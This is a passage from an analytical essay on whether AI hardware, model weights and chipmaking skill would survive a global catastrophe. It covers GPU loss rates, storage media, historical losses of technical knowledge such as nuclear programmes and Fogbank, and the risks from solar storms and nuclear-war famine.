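Of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, 2.0 to 2.6 million would be left after 20 years at a loss rate of 9% a year. That is more than OpenAI had available in 2025. At 25% a year, 80,000 to 110,000 would be left, roughly what OpenAI had in 2023. Even at the higher rate, a substantial number would survive, though they would be scattered around the world and many would lack working servers.

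The twenty-year figures are much less reliable than the one-year figures because they assume a constant failure rate, which the data contradict. Failure rates are often high in new clusters. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs in which engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults. If failures at the 2% rate had been permanent, they would have emptied the cluster within a year. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites a sevenfold variation in failure rate over time in a cluster of 16,000 A100s. On Titan, failures peaked at around three and a half years, and one of the two failure types had a second peak later.

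When the failure rate changes over time, the fraction of chips still working is e^−x, where x is the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose chips fail at 5% a year for five years and then at 30% a year as they wear out. After 20 years, x is 5 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.30 = 4.75, so fewer than 1% of the chips still work. Someone who had measured only the first five years and assumed a constant 5% rate would have predicted 37%. Current AI chips have not been in use long enough to rule out such a late rise.

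### What would raise or lower the rate

Salvage would lower the failure rate. Technicians could take power supplies, fans, drives and network cards from dead servers to keep others running. If salvage fixes a share *s* of the faults that would otherwise be permanent, the rate falls to λ(1 − *s*), so fixing a third of them would cut it from 9% to 6% a year and delay the halfway point from 7.7 years to 11.6. Technicians couldn't fix every fault this way. High-bandwidth memory, the largest cause of stoppages in Meta's newer count, sits in the same package as the processor and can't be replaced with ordinary tools. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that Titan's GPUs failed because a resistor on the circuit board corroded, which a skilled technician with the right part could in principle replace.

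Lighter use probably helps as well. Oak Ridge found that GPUs failed more in the more heavily used parts of Titan. An operator could run half of the surviving chips at a time and store the rest. This would halve the rate of loss if chips did not age while switched off, but they do age a little, from damp and corrosion for instance, so the real gain would be smaller.

Heat shortens chips' lives, and Titan's GPUs failed more often the further they were from the cool air. If poor cooling doubled a 9% annual failure rate, half the chips would be gone in under four years. With no cooling at all, chips automatically slow down and then switch off, so service would stop before the chips were lost. A damaged society might find older machines much easier to keep running. An eight-chip A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts and runs in an ordinary air-cooled room, while Nvidia's current 72-chip racks draw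 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid piped to the chips.

### Running a model outlasts training one

Salpekar and colleagues designed their training methods for clusters of about 100,000 GPUs. Running a finished model requires only enough memory to hold the weights and some working space. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama 3 model that Meta trained on 16,384 chips takes up 810 gigabytes and fits on 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those 16 chips don't have enough memory to train the model, and even if they did, they would need about 150 years to repeat just the 54 days of training in Meta's count.

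Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, so the second row below assumes one trillion parameters. The power figures assume 700 watts per H100, doubled to cover servers, cooling and buildings.

| Task | Hardware | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | About 100,000 GPUs on a fast network | About 140 megawatts |
| Run one copy of a trillion-parameter model | About 32 H100s in four servers | About 45 kilowatts |
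| Run a compressed 8-billion-parameter model | One laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory | Under 100 watts |

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s loses a quarter of its remaining stock each year, in the sense of the curve above. After about seven years it could no longer repeat Meta's 2024 run, but it would have enough chips for one copy of the trillion-parameter model for about 32 years. At a 9% annual loss, these times are 20 and 89 years. The 89-year figure isn't meaningful in practice, since cables, pumps and power supplies would fail long before then. Failures also do less harm to a running model than to a training run, because the operator can load the weights onto another server and ask the question again.

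One copy might serve a laboratory or a government department, though that is very little compared with today's services. Modest training runs would also remain possible for a good while after frontier training ended. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, with four spare servers and hardware trouble almost every week. Survivors with a few hundred matching chips and some spares could do the same.

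Small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would be the hardest to lose. Rounding each parameter to four bits shrinks the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to about four gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The computer has to read the whole file from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one), so a laptop that moves 50 gigabytes a second can produce about 12 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Small models contain less knowledge and make more mistakes than the leading ones, but free software runs them on ordinary processors, a solar panel can supply the power, and there are far more personal computers than AI servers.

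### Keeping the files

Model weights are easy to keep as long as there is power and someone to copy them to a new drive whenever an old one shows signs of failing. Without power, how long they last depends heavily on the storage medium.

| Medium | Rough life without power | Difficulty for a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Months to a few years | The charge that stores the data leaks away |
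| Hard drive | Often a decade or more | The data outlast the moving parts |
| Magnetic tape | Up to about 30 years | Needs a working drive of a compatible generation |
| Archival film | 500 to 1,000 years by design | Needs a scanner and a decoder |
| Microfilm, acid-free paper | Centuries | Holds very little |

The lifetimes in the table are design lives and rules of thumb, and heat or damp shortens all of them. Data centres rely heavily on solid-state drives, which hold data for the shortest time of any medium listed. The industry's endurance standard requires a worn consumer drive to hold its data without power for a year at 30°C, and a worn data-centre drive for only three months at 40°C. Newer drives with little wear hold data much longer.

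Paper is better suited to storing training methods than model weights. If a dense printed code fits 100 kilobytes on a page, the four-gigabyte model would fill 40,000 pages, and a two-terabyte model with a trillion parameters would fill 20 million. A description of how to build and train such models might fit in one book, although its readers would still need chips and skills that can't be learned from books.

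Having many copies of a model makes up for fragile storage media. If each copy has a chance *p* of surviving, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* copies survives is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 50 copies and a *p* of only 10%, that chance is 99.5%. Popular open-weight models have many more than 50 copies in many countries. The most capable private models may have only a few, in data centres that depend on similar equipment and perhaps the same power grid, so their copies could well fail together.

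A surviving file can also contain small errors. During one of Meta's training runs, the values of 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers had to trace the error back through the model to find the server that caused it. Owners can detect damage to stored weights with checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, but repairing the damage requires redundant data or a second copy.

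Stored weights are useless without software. Running the model requires a description of how the parameters fit together, the rules for turning text into numbers, and a program that carries out the calculation. On AI servers, that program relies on compatible versions of drivers, an operating system and firmware, and some commercial software won't start without contacting its maker's licence server. A careful archivist would store all of this together and test it on a machine with no internet connection. For a small open model, the software can be a single program and its source code.

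### After decades without power

After a year in a dry building with the power off, most AI servers would probably start again, perhaps with new backup batteries, though some solid-state drives might have lost their data. After five years, the solid-state drives could not be relied on to have kept their data, but most hard drives and tapes should still be readable. Any estimate for twenty years is guesswork, because no current type of AI server is anywhere near that old. The Titan supercomputer's resistors began to fail from corrosion after about four years in a maintained, air-conditioned machine room, which is a bad sign for servers in an abandoned one.

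The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it very unlikely that people could simply switch an old AI system back on after a catastrophe that set technology back by at least a century. He raises the question because, if the catastrophe came after the arrival of superintelligence, reviving safe AI systems would lower rerun risk. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and chips degrade. He expects that the hardware would be dead by the time survivors could power a data centre, and that they would have to reinvent much of chipmaking and computing before they could run the old systems. Nearly all unmaintained digital archives would have decayed too. He therefore favours putting the most important knowledge about AI safety on paper, microfilm or etched metal beforehand.

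One of his readers replied that people would be unlikely to let such valuable systems decay. For the first couple of decades they would still have working hardware, which would give them the advice of a superintelligent AI and possibly the help of robots. They could move the weights from solid-state drives to hard drives and later to something more durable. Meanwhile, they could work out the least maintenance or chip production needed to keep a few systems running indefinitely.

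The measured loss rates give the reply some support, at least for the first two decades. Even if a large site lost 25% of its chips each year, it would have hundreds left after 20 years, and one copy of a model needs a few dozen. But those rates come from clusters with power, cooling and full-time staff. They don't apply if, as MacAskill assumes, the grid is down for decades and nobody looks after the server rooms.

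The two views differ on whether some group keeps power, working machines and the will to maintain them without a break. If maintenance stops everywhere for 20 years, MacAskill is probably right about the AI servers, and the archives on film and paper become the main hope. The reply requires only that maintenance continue in one place, such as a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam with a few dozen people who know the equipment. That seems a modest requirement, unless those people have to spend their time finding food.

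The reply has a second weak point if the setback comes before superintelligence, because survivors would have only models like today's to advise them. Nobody has tested whether such models could guide a small community through making even simple chips. Without new chips, good maintenance would only delay the failure of the existing ones.

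## Historical cases of technical knowledge lost and rebuilt

Once the old chips have failed, people have to make new ones, and much of the skill this takes is tacit. If the people who have it die or scatter, others must relearn it through practice. Nobody has yet lost and rebuilt an advanced chip industry, so the best evidence comes from smaller losses, from attempts to copy a technology without its makers' help, and from nuclear weapons programs, where sociologists have interviewed designers at length.

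### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) ask in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store and copy. Their newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives riding a bicycle as an example of tacit knowledge, since most people can do it but few can explain how. They argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to repeat much of the original work, even with all the documents.

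Part of the study's evidence is that physicists in the wartime Manhattan Project badly underestimated the work needed to design the bomb. By April 1943 the idea of the bomb was essentially complete, and Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, according to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

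Much of the extra work was engineering. The staff had to learn how to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, how to detonate a shell of it at every point at almost the same moment, and how to cast plutonium. In 18 months they received more than 20,000 explosive castings for test implosions and rejected many others.

Decades later, nuclear weapon designers still needed experience, even with computers. American designers used programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive energy was within 25% of it. They said that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had between 50 and 70 experienced designers. One had tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew and had given up. Many designers opposed a ban on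 nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress experience, but colleagues who favoured a ban agreed with them about its importance.

The spread of nuclear weapons is a more independent test of whether documents are enough. If they were, countries that had the documents should have built a bomb much faster than the Americans did.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Help from an earlier programme | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb |
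|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description from a spy | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Los Alamos veterans and their notes | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known for the design | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment | 3 |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. These were part of a much larger collection, about 10,000 pages according to a Soviet physicist quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided to copy the American bomb because that seemed safest. He requested 70 people, was asked why he needed so many, and eventually needed many times that number. He later said his team still had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

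Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Britain first planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The weapons staff never found a way to cast the explosive to exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape.

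None of this gives a reliable figure for how long relearning takes. Almost every country in the record also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial task, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The first tests abroad all seem to have worked, which would be surprising if the newcomers had lacked some essential skill. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which the Livermore laboratory gave three young physicists with no weapons experience access to unclassified information only. Within about three years they produced a credible design, although nobody built it. The episode suggests that able people can recover a design from published sources fairly quickly, and that building the weapon takes longer.

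Iraq is the best example of a country that tried to solve this problem by buying equipment. From the mid-1970s it bought vacuum furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and software from Western companies, but by 1991 it still had no nuclear bomb. Inspectors blamed a lack of skilled personnel, although Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also forced the programme to take a harder route.

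Skill can also fade while an organisation still exists. During a three-year pause in American nuclear testing from 1958, some senior designers left the weapons laboratories, and one who stayed recalled that the younger designers came to trust their calculations more. Gusterson (2005) describes the same laboratories later, after testing had ended, trying to train new designers on weapons they could not explode. Even a new epoxy in an old warhead could alarm designers, because they weren't sure the warhead would still work.

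### Fogbank

The newcomers in those cases tried to acquire someone else's skill, whereas the United States had to recover its own skill at making Fogbank. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, and that it sits between the warhead's two stages. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, closed after completing the last W76 in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish the W76.

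GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the makers had kept few records, that almost all the experts had by then retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities. NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and allowed two years to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches, and an urgent effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready.

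An impurity caused the trouble. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports, citing a 2009 article from a Los Alamos journal, that staff reconstructed the process from historical records but their new material came out purer than the old. The warhead needed the old level of impurity, so they had to revise the process to restore it. The original makers had apparently achieved this level without having to think about it, in which case even excellent records might have left it out.

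Some dispute that lost skill was to blame. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the auditors' report as evidence of terrible management but not of a lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that production resumed once officials simply gave it some emphasis. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that an NNSA spokesman denied the department had lost crucial skills, but also that engineers had failed to duplicate the material in a series of attempts over several years.

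The auditors put much of the blame on management. In 2000, NNSA dropped the idea of an easier substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead that such assumptions are often wrong. In 2003, it stopped funding work at the pilot plant. But better management would have helped mostly by giving staff more time to relearn the process, which they would have had to do anyway. The effort took eight years, only one more than planned, under unusually good conditions. The government was rich and had a working pilot plant, some records, and old warheads that still contained the material.

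### Small groups and the Tasmanian case

Knowledge of how to make Fogbank disappeared within about a decade, partly because few people had ever made it. Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) proposes a general mechanism by which small groups lose skills, and applies it to Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia. He reads the evidence as showing that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable technologies over about 8,000 years, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing and barbed spears. The island had about 4,000 people in the 18th century, according to a Michael Balter article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012).

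In the model, everyone in a new generation of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled member of the old one. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so now and then a learner surpasses the teacher through luck or insight. The more people try, the more likely it is that somebody does. With the probability distribution Henrich chose, average skill changes in each generation by

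Δ*z* = −α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

Skill holds steady at a population size of *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 620 people if α is seven times β and about 4,500 if it is nine times β. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, even with everyone copying the best available teacher.

Critics have attacked both the model and the archaeology. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects to the model's strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they learn. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarises other objections: Bentley and O'Brien found that population size had a much weaker effect under more realistic assumptions, and Read pointed to small populations that kept highly complex technologies (Henrich has replied to him). Vaesen and several co-authors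 (2016) concluded that population size is not a reliable explanation for the changes archaeologists have found.

The data are mixed too. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. By contrast, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a paper-plane experiment in which flight distances improved over successive generations of participants when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because more examples overloaded their memory. The same paper cites an archaeological review arguing that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, such as canoes, so there may have been no overall loss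 to explain.

If the model is right, preserving chipmaking skills depends on how many people are learning each speciality. The United States had about 250 million people in the late 1980s but only a few dozen experienced bomb designers. A disaster could therefore end a speciality in lithography even if most of humanity survived. But the model leaves out writing, measuring instruments and schools, which all help people surpass a poor teacher. It gives reason to worry about tiny specialities, but is of very little use for estimating how fast a modern industry would decline.

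### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's move into Arizona shows how long it takes to pass on chipmaking skill even when none of it has been lost. The company announced its first fab there in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and promised production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. It also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more. By the summer of 2024, roughly half of the site's about 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

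TSMC's Arizona plant began producing 4-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2024, the year the company had first promised. Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC's American business, said the share of usable chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The transfer worked, but it took about three and a half years from the start of construction, while TSMC often needs about two in Taiwan. Permits, safety disputes and a shortage of construction labour explain part of the difference, so the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge can't explain all of it.

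The new fab's supply chain also still ran through Taiwan. In October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but such wafers had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The fab used a family of processes that TSMC had run in Taiwan since 2020. A second Arizona fab, for more advanced chips, was due to start production in 2027.

### China's EUV machine

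China has far less help with lithography. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of ASML's EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays that the team completed the machine in early 2025 and that it could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

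China's effort involves more than 3,000 researchers across lithography and other chipmaking equipment, according to Chinese media reports cited by Asia Times. Different institutes took on the light source, the optics and the assembly of the whole machine. Ground News' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a summary of the Reuters investigation, mentions a group of about 100 recent graduates who reverse-engineered parts, including some salvaged from older ASML machines. Reuters also reported that former ASML engineers worked on the project, so China had some of the tacit knowledge too.

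Mirrors are a major obstacle to China's development of EUV lithography. ASML has only one supplier for some of them, the German company Zeiss. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* explains that if such a mirror were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car. Chinese suppliers reportedly can't match this smoothness yet.

The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In mid-2026 Reuters reported that China had started producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet machines, but that the EUV machine "remains years from production". Much of this rests on unnamed sources. The *Global Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, dismissed the December report as a product of Western unease.

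For comparison, ASML had a first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the mass market in 2019. If China succeeds in 2030, it will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years instead of 18. But the project had been running for about six years before the prototype became public, so the whole catch-up would take over a decade. China is doing this with a huge economy, second-hand parts and continued purchases of ASML's less advanced machines. Even the older technology has been hard to master commercially. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts the leading Chinese lithography company's share of the world market at 4% in its strongest category, machines for older kinds of chips. (Some of that may be customers' loyalty to established suppliers.)

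### How far AI methods can be written down

AI methods look much easier to preserve. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, is about 15 pages. Programmers have published code that trains a small language model in a few hundred lines. The Llama 3 paper covers the model's data, hardware and training in about 90 pages. The main algorithmic ideas could plausibly fit into a short book.

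The atomic bomb is a problem for this argument. The notes of Serber's five lectures set out the bomb's main ideas in 24 pages, but Los Alamos still needed thousands of people to turn them into a weapon.

Large training runs require practical skill. In 2022 Meta published a logbook of more than 100 pages recording the crashes, guesses and repairs in a run that trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 992 GPUs. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. A reader can learn a lot from such a log, but probably not how to judge when to intervene. Leading developers now publish much less about how they manage training runs or select their data.

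Still, people can probably relearn this craft faster than chipmaking. They can practise on small models and see the results within hours, whereas a wafer may take months to finish. Much of the skill also ends up in software, which is easy to copy. New AI companies have also caught up quickly. xAI, founded in 2023, had a model close to the best by February 2025, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in the same year, had one in January 2025. Both started with chips, money and capable staff, and xAI hired researchers from its rivals. By contrast, Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker founded in 2022 with state money and technical help from IBM, does not plan mass production before 2027.

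After a setback, the short book is therefore most useful where some chips survive. A few hundred people with old hardware could train small models, make mistakes and recover much of the craft. Without chips, nobody could practise, and people would later have to relearn the judgement that Meta's engineers had acquired.

### The value of knowing that it works

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their thesis by noting that a success shows everyone else that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. Before 1945 the French, German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense. Hiroshima changed that, and the Soviet project went from a modest research effort to a top national priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade France that a country other than a superpower could build one. The Soviet team also knew that a plutonium bomb would work, so it did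 not have to develop a uranium bomb equally fast.

The benefit is clearer with the hydrogen bomb, because doubts about early designs had delayed the Americans. Three of the four countries that followed went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie reports that designers were more confident that explicit knowledge was enough for this second step, which may also explain some of the speed.

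Something similar happened in AI after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published a method that achieved comparable results. Other laboratories were already working on the idea, so o1 doesn't fully explain how quickly this happened, but it showed them that the approach was worth a large investment. In lithography, Nikon and Canon both gave up on EUV while its prospects were uncertain. China's engineers now know that an EUV machine is possible and which light source and mirrors to aim for.

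A society rebuilding its chip industry would have the same advantage and could skip most of the dead ends, as long as it remembered what the old chips could do. It would still have to train people, which took five to ten years per person in weapons design, and it would need thousands of suppliers, many of them specialised. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that nuclear disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the whole network of materials, skills and institutions breaks down.

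The Soviet and British programmes knew that the bomb worked and had a good description of it, yet neither was faster than the Manhattan Project. Both had to build their own factories and teams, and after a collapse the chip industry would have to do the same on a much larger scale. If TSMC's engineers and suppliers survived the loss of its fabs, the company's experience in Arizona would be the closer precedent. If ASML and its specialists were gone too, China's experience would be a better guide, though probably an optimistic one, because China has drawn on ASML's parts, machines and former staff throughout.

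## Models of global catastrophe and industrial recovery

Which of these precedents applied would depend on the cause of the loss. Some disasters would disable the machines but leave the engineers unharmed, and others would do the opposite. The table lists the main events that could set back AI far beyond one region, and how each would affect chips, power, trade and people.

| Event | Chips | Power | Trade | People | Basis of the estimates |
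|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme solar storm | Almost all intact | Out across large regions | Disrupted | Few immediate deaths | Physical models; judgement on repair times |
| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Some damaged | Out across much of a continent | Disrupted | Few immediate deaths | Old tests and judgement |
| Nuclear war | Many destroyed | Out in the countries at war | Largely stopped | Up to billions dead | Physical models of climate and harvests; judgement on society |
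| Severe pandemic | Intact | Fails if too few staff can work | Sharply reduced | Perhaps half of humanity dead | Historical analogy and judgement |

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere emits an electromagnetic pulse that can overload grids and burn out electronics over a very wide area. An American test in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Estimates of how many AI chips such a pulse would ruin are largely guesswork, because the tests were done when electronics were much less delicate.

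### Extreme solar storms

The sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud hits the Earth with its magnetic field pointing south, it disturbs the Earth's field, and the changing field creates a voltage in the ground. The voltage drives currents through long conductors such as power lines. These currents enter and leave the grid where transformers connect to the ground.

Grids use alternating current, which completes 50 or 60 cycles a second. The currents caused by a geomagnetic storm change so slowly that they act like direct current. According to *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026), they shift the magnetic field in a transformer's core in one direction, so the core saturates during half of each cycle. The transformer then overheats and draws far more reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields in equipment but does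 no useful work. If this happens to many transformers at once, the voltage can collapse and shut down the grid.

A shutdown of this kind can protect the equipment. In Québec in March 1989, a shutdown cut power to about six million people, most of them for around nine hours, but direct damage to equipment came to only $6.5 million. The outcome is much worse if heat ruins the transformers, because large ones are built to order and buyers now often wait two to four years for them.

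*Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) models this second outcome for the United States. The researchers calculated ground voltages for storms of a strength that occurs once in 100, 150 or 250 years, applied these to a map of 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines, and gave each transformer a chance of failure that rises with the current through it. In the modelled 250-year storm, overheated transformers left about 5.7 million people without power, at a cost of $2.04 billion a day.

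The researchers call this estimate a lower bound because it leaves out voltage collapse and failures that spread from one part of the grid to another. But two of their assumptions raise it. Their storm map combines the peak value at every site, though no single storm would produce all those peaks at once. They also give a transformer a 50% chance of malfunctioning at 75 amperes per phase, according to *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026). That threshold comes from a North American standard that only requires operators to check for overheating above it. The storm of May 2024 reached nearly half the peak ground voltage of the model's 100-year storm and caused no large blackout.

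Oughton and colleagues deliberately give no repair time. Published outage lengths run from hours to a decade, and they depend mainly on how many transformers burn out:

- NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, concluded in 2012 that the likeliest result of a severe storm was voltage collapse, with power back in hours or days.
- The insurance market Lloyd's suggested in 2013 that 20–40 million Americans could lose power for between 16 days and two years.
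- A 2008 workshop report from the US National Academies relayed an estimate of 130 million people affected and four to ten years to recover. This assumed permanent damage to more than 300 large transformers.

The four-to-ten-year figure is the only one that would amount to a supply setback for AI, and experience since then hasn't supported it.

Estimates of how often such storms occur also vary widely. The benchmark is the Carrington storm of September 1859. *Solar extreme events* (2015) cites two estimates of the chance of another storm that size per decade: 12%, from Peter Riley, and 3%, from a different analysis of essentially the same data. In *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017), Riley and Love got 10.3% by fitting a power law to the record and 3.0% by fitting a lognormal curve. The 95% ranges, 0.9–18.7% and 0.6–9.0%, overlap so much that either curve could be right. *Short term Variability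 of the Sun Earth System* (2015) adds an estimate of 4–6% and another of one storm in 500 years, or about 2% per decade.

The choice of curve matters so much because instruments have never recorded a storm that strong. Suppose that storms above strength 300 come once a decade and storms above 600 once a century. A power law and an exponential curve can both fit these two points exactly. Under the power law, each doubling of strength makes storms ten times rarer, so one above 1,200 comes once in 1,000 years. Under the exponential curve, each additional 300 makes them ten times rarer, so one above 1,200 comes once in 10,000 years.

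David Roodman, in Coefficient Giving's *updating my risk estimate for the geomagnetic big one*, argues that the 12% figure results from assuming a power law at the outset, and that the data favour an exponential curve. *Extreme solar events* (2022) has a good counterargument. Scientists measure these storms by how far they depress the magnetic field near the equator, and one analysis put the 1,000-year storm at 845 nanotesla. There is evidence that three storms have exceeded this in the past 160 years or so. If the true rate were one in 1,000 years, the chance of three or more in that time would be below one in a thousand. (The strength of the older storms is itself a reconstruction, and estimates for 1859 differ by about a factor of two.)

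A probability of 3–10% per decade for the storm is therefore reasonable, but a long blackout is less likely. If one such storm in ten destroyed enough transformers to black out a large region for a year, the chance of such a blackout would be 0.3–1% per decade.

In Oughton and colleagues' model, the highest ground voltages occur around the Great Lakes and in the north-eastern United States. *GIC--Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) reports that simulated extreme storms move the danger zone towards the equator, but only as far as the southern United States and central and southern Europe. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, is much closer to the equator. A solar storm would therefore threaten the power supply of many data centres but probably not disrupt most advanced chip production.

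### Nuclear war and the dispute over soot

A nuclear war could remove all four things at once. In the models, though, most of the deaths come from hunger in countries that no bomb hits. Burning cities produce soot, and if the fires lift it above the rain clouds it can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. The mass of soot that gets that high is

*M* = *n* · *a* · *f* · *s* · *u*,

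where *n* is the number of weapons, *a* the area each one burns, *f* the fuel per unit of area, *s* the share of the fuel that turns into soot, and *u* the share of the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known famine estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, passed the results to models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped.

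| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, with allies | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

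The climate and harvest results come from physical models that take the amount of soot as an input, and most of the dispute is about that input. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons and found that only a small part of the soot rose high enough to last. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area, based on an American suburb, held too little fuel for a firestorm, and that the simulation stopped too soon. A 2020 study from the Livermore laboratory found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Either side could be biased, since Robock's group has argued for decades that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, and both laboratories design nuclear weapons.

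Because the formula is a product, moderate corrections to its factors multiply. If the true values of *f*, *s* and *u* were each half of what Xia and colleagues assumed, *M* would fall to an eighth, or about 19 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia. Judging by the second row of the table, roughly a billion people would still lack food. If almost no soot rose high enough, cooling would not cause a worldwide famine, but the war itself would still kill several hundred million people.

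The assumption that all food trade stops is a judgement and could be too pessimistic, as could the assumption that farmers hardly adapt. But the famine figures leave out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and government in the countries at war.

Nearly all advanced chipmaking is in the Northern Hemisphere, which would suffer most of the explosions and the worst cooling. Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America would have a better chance of feeding themselves, but they have no advanced fabs and few people who have worked in one.

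### Severe pandemics

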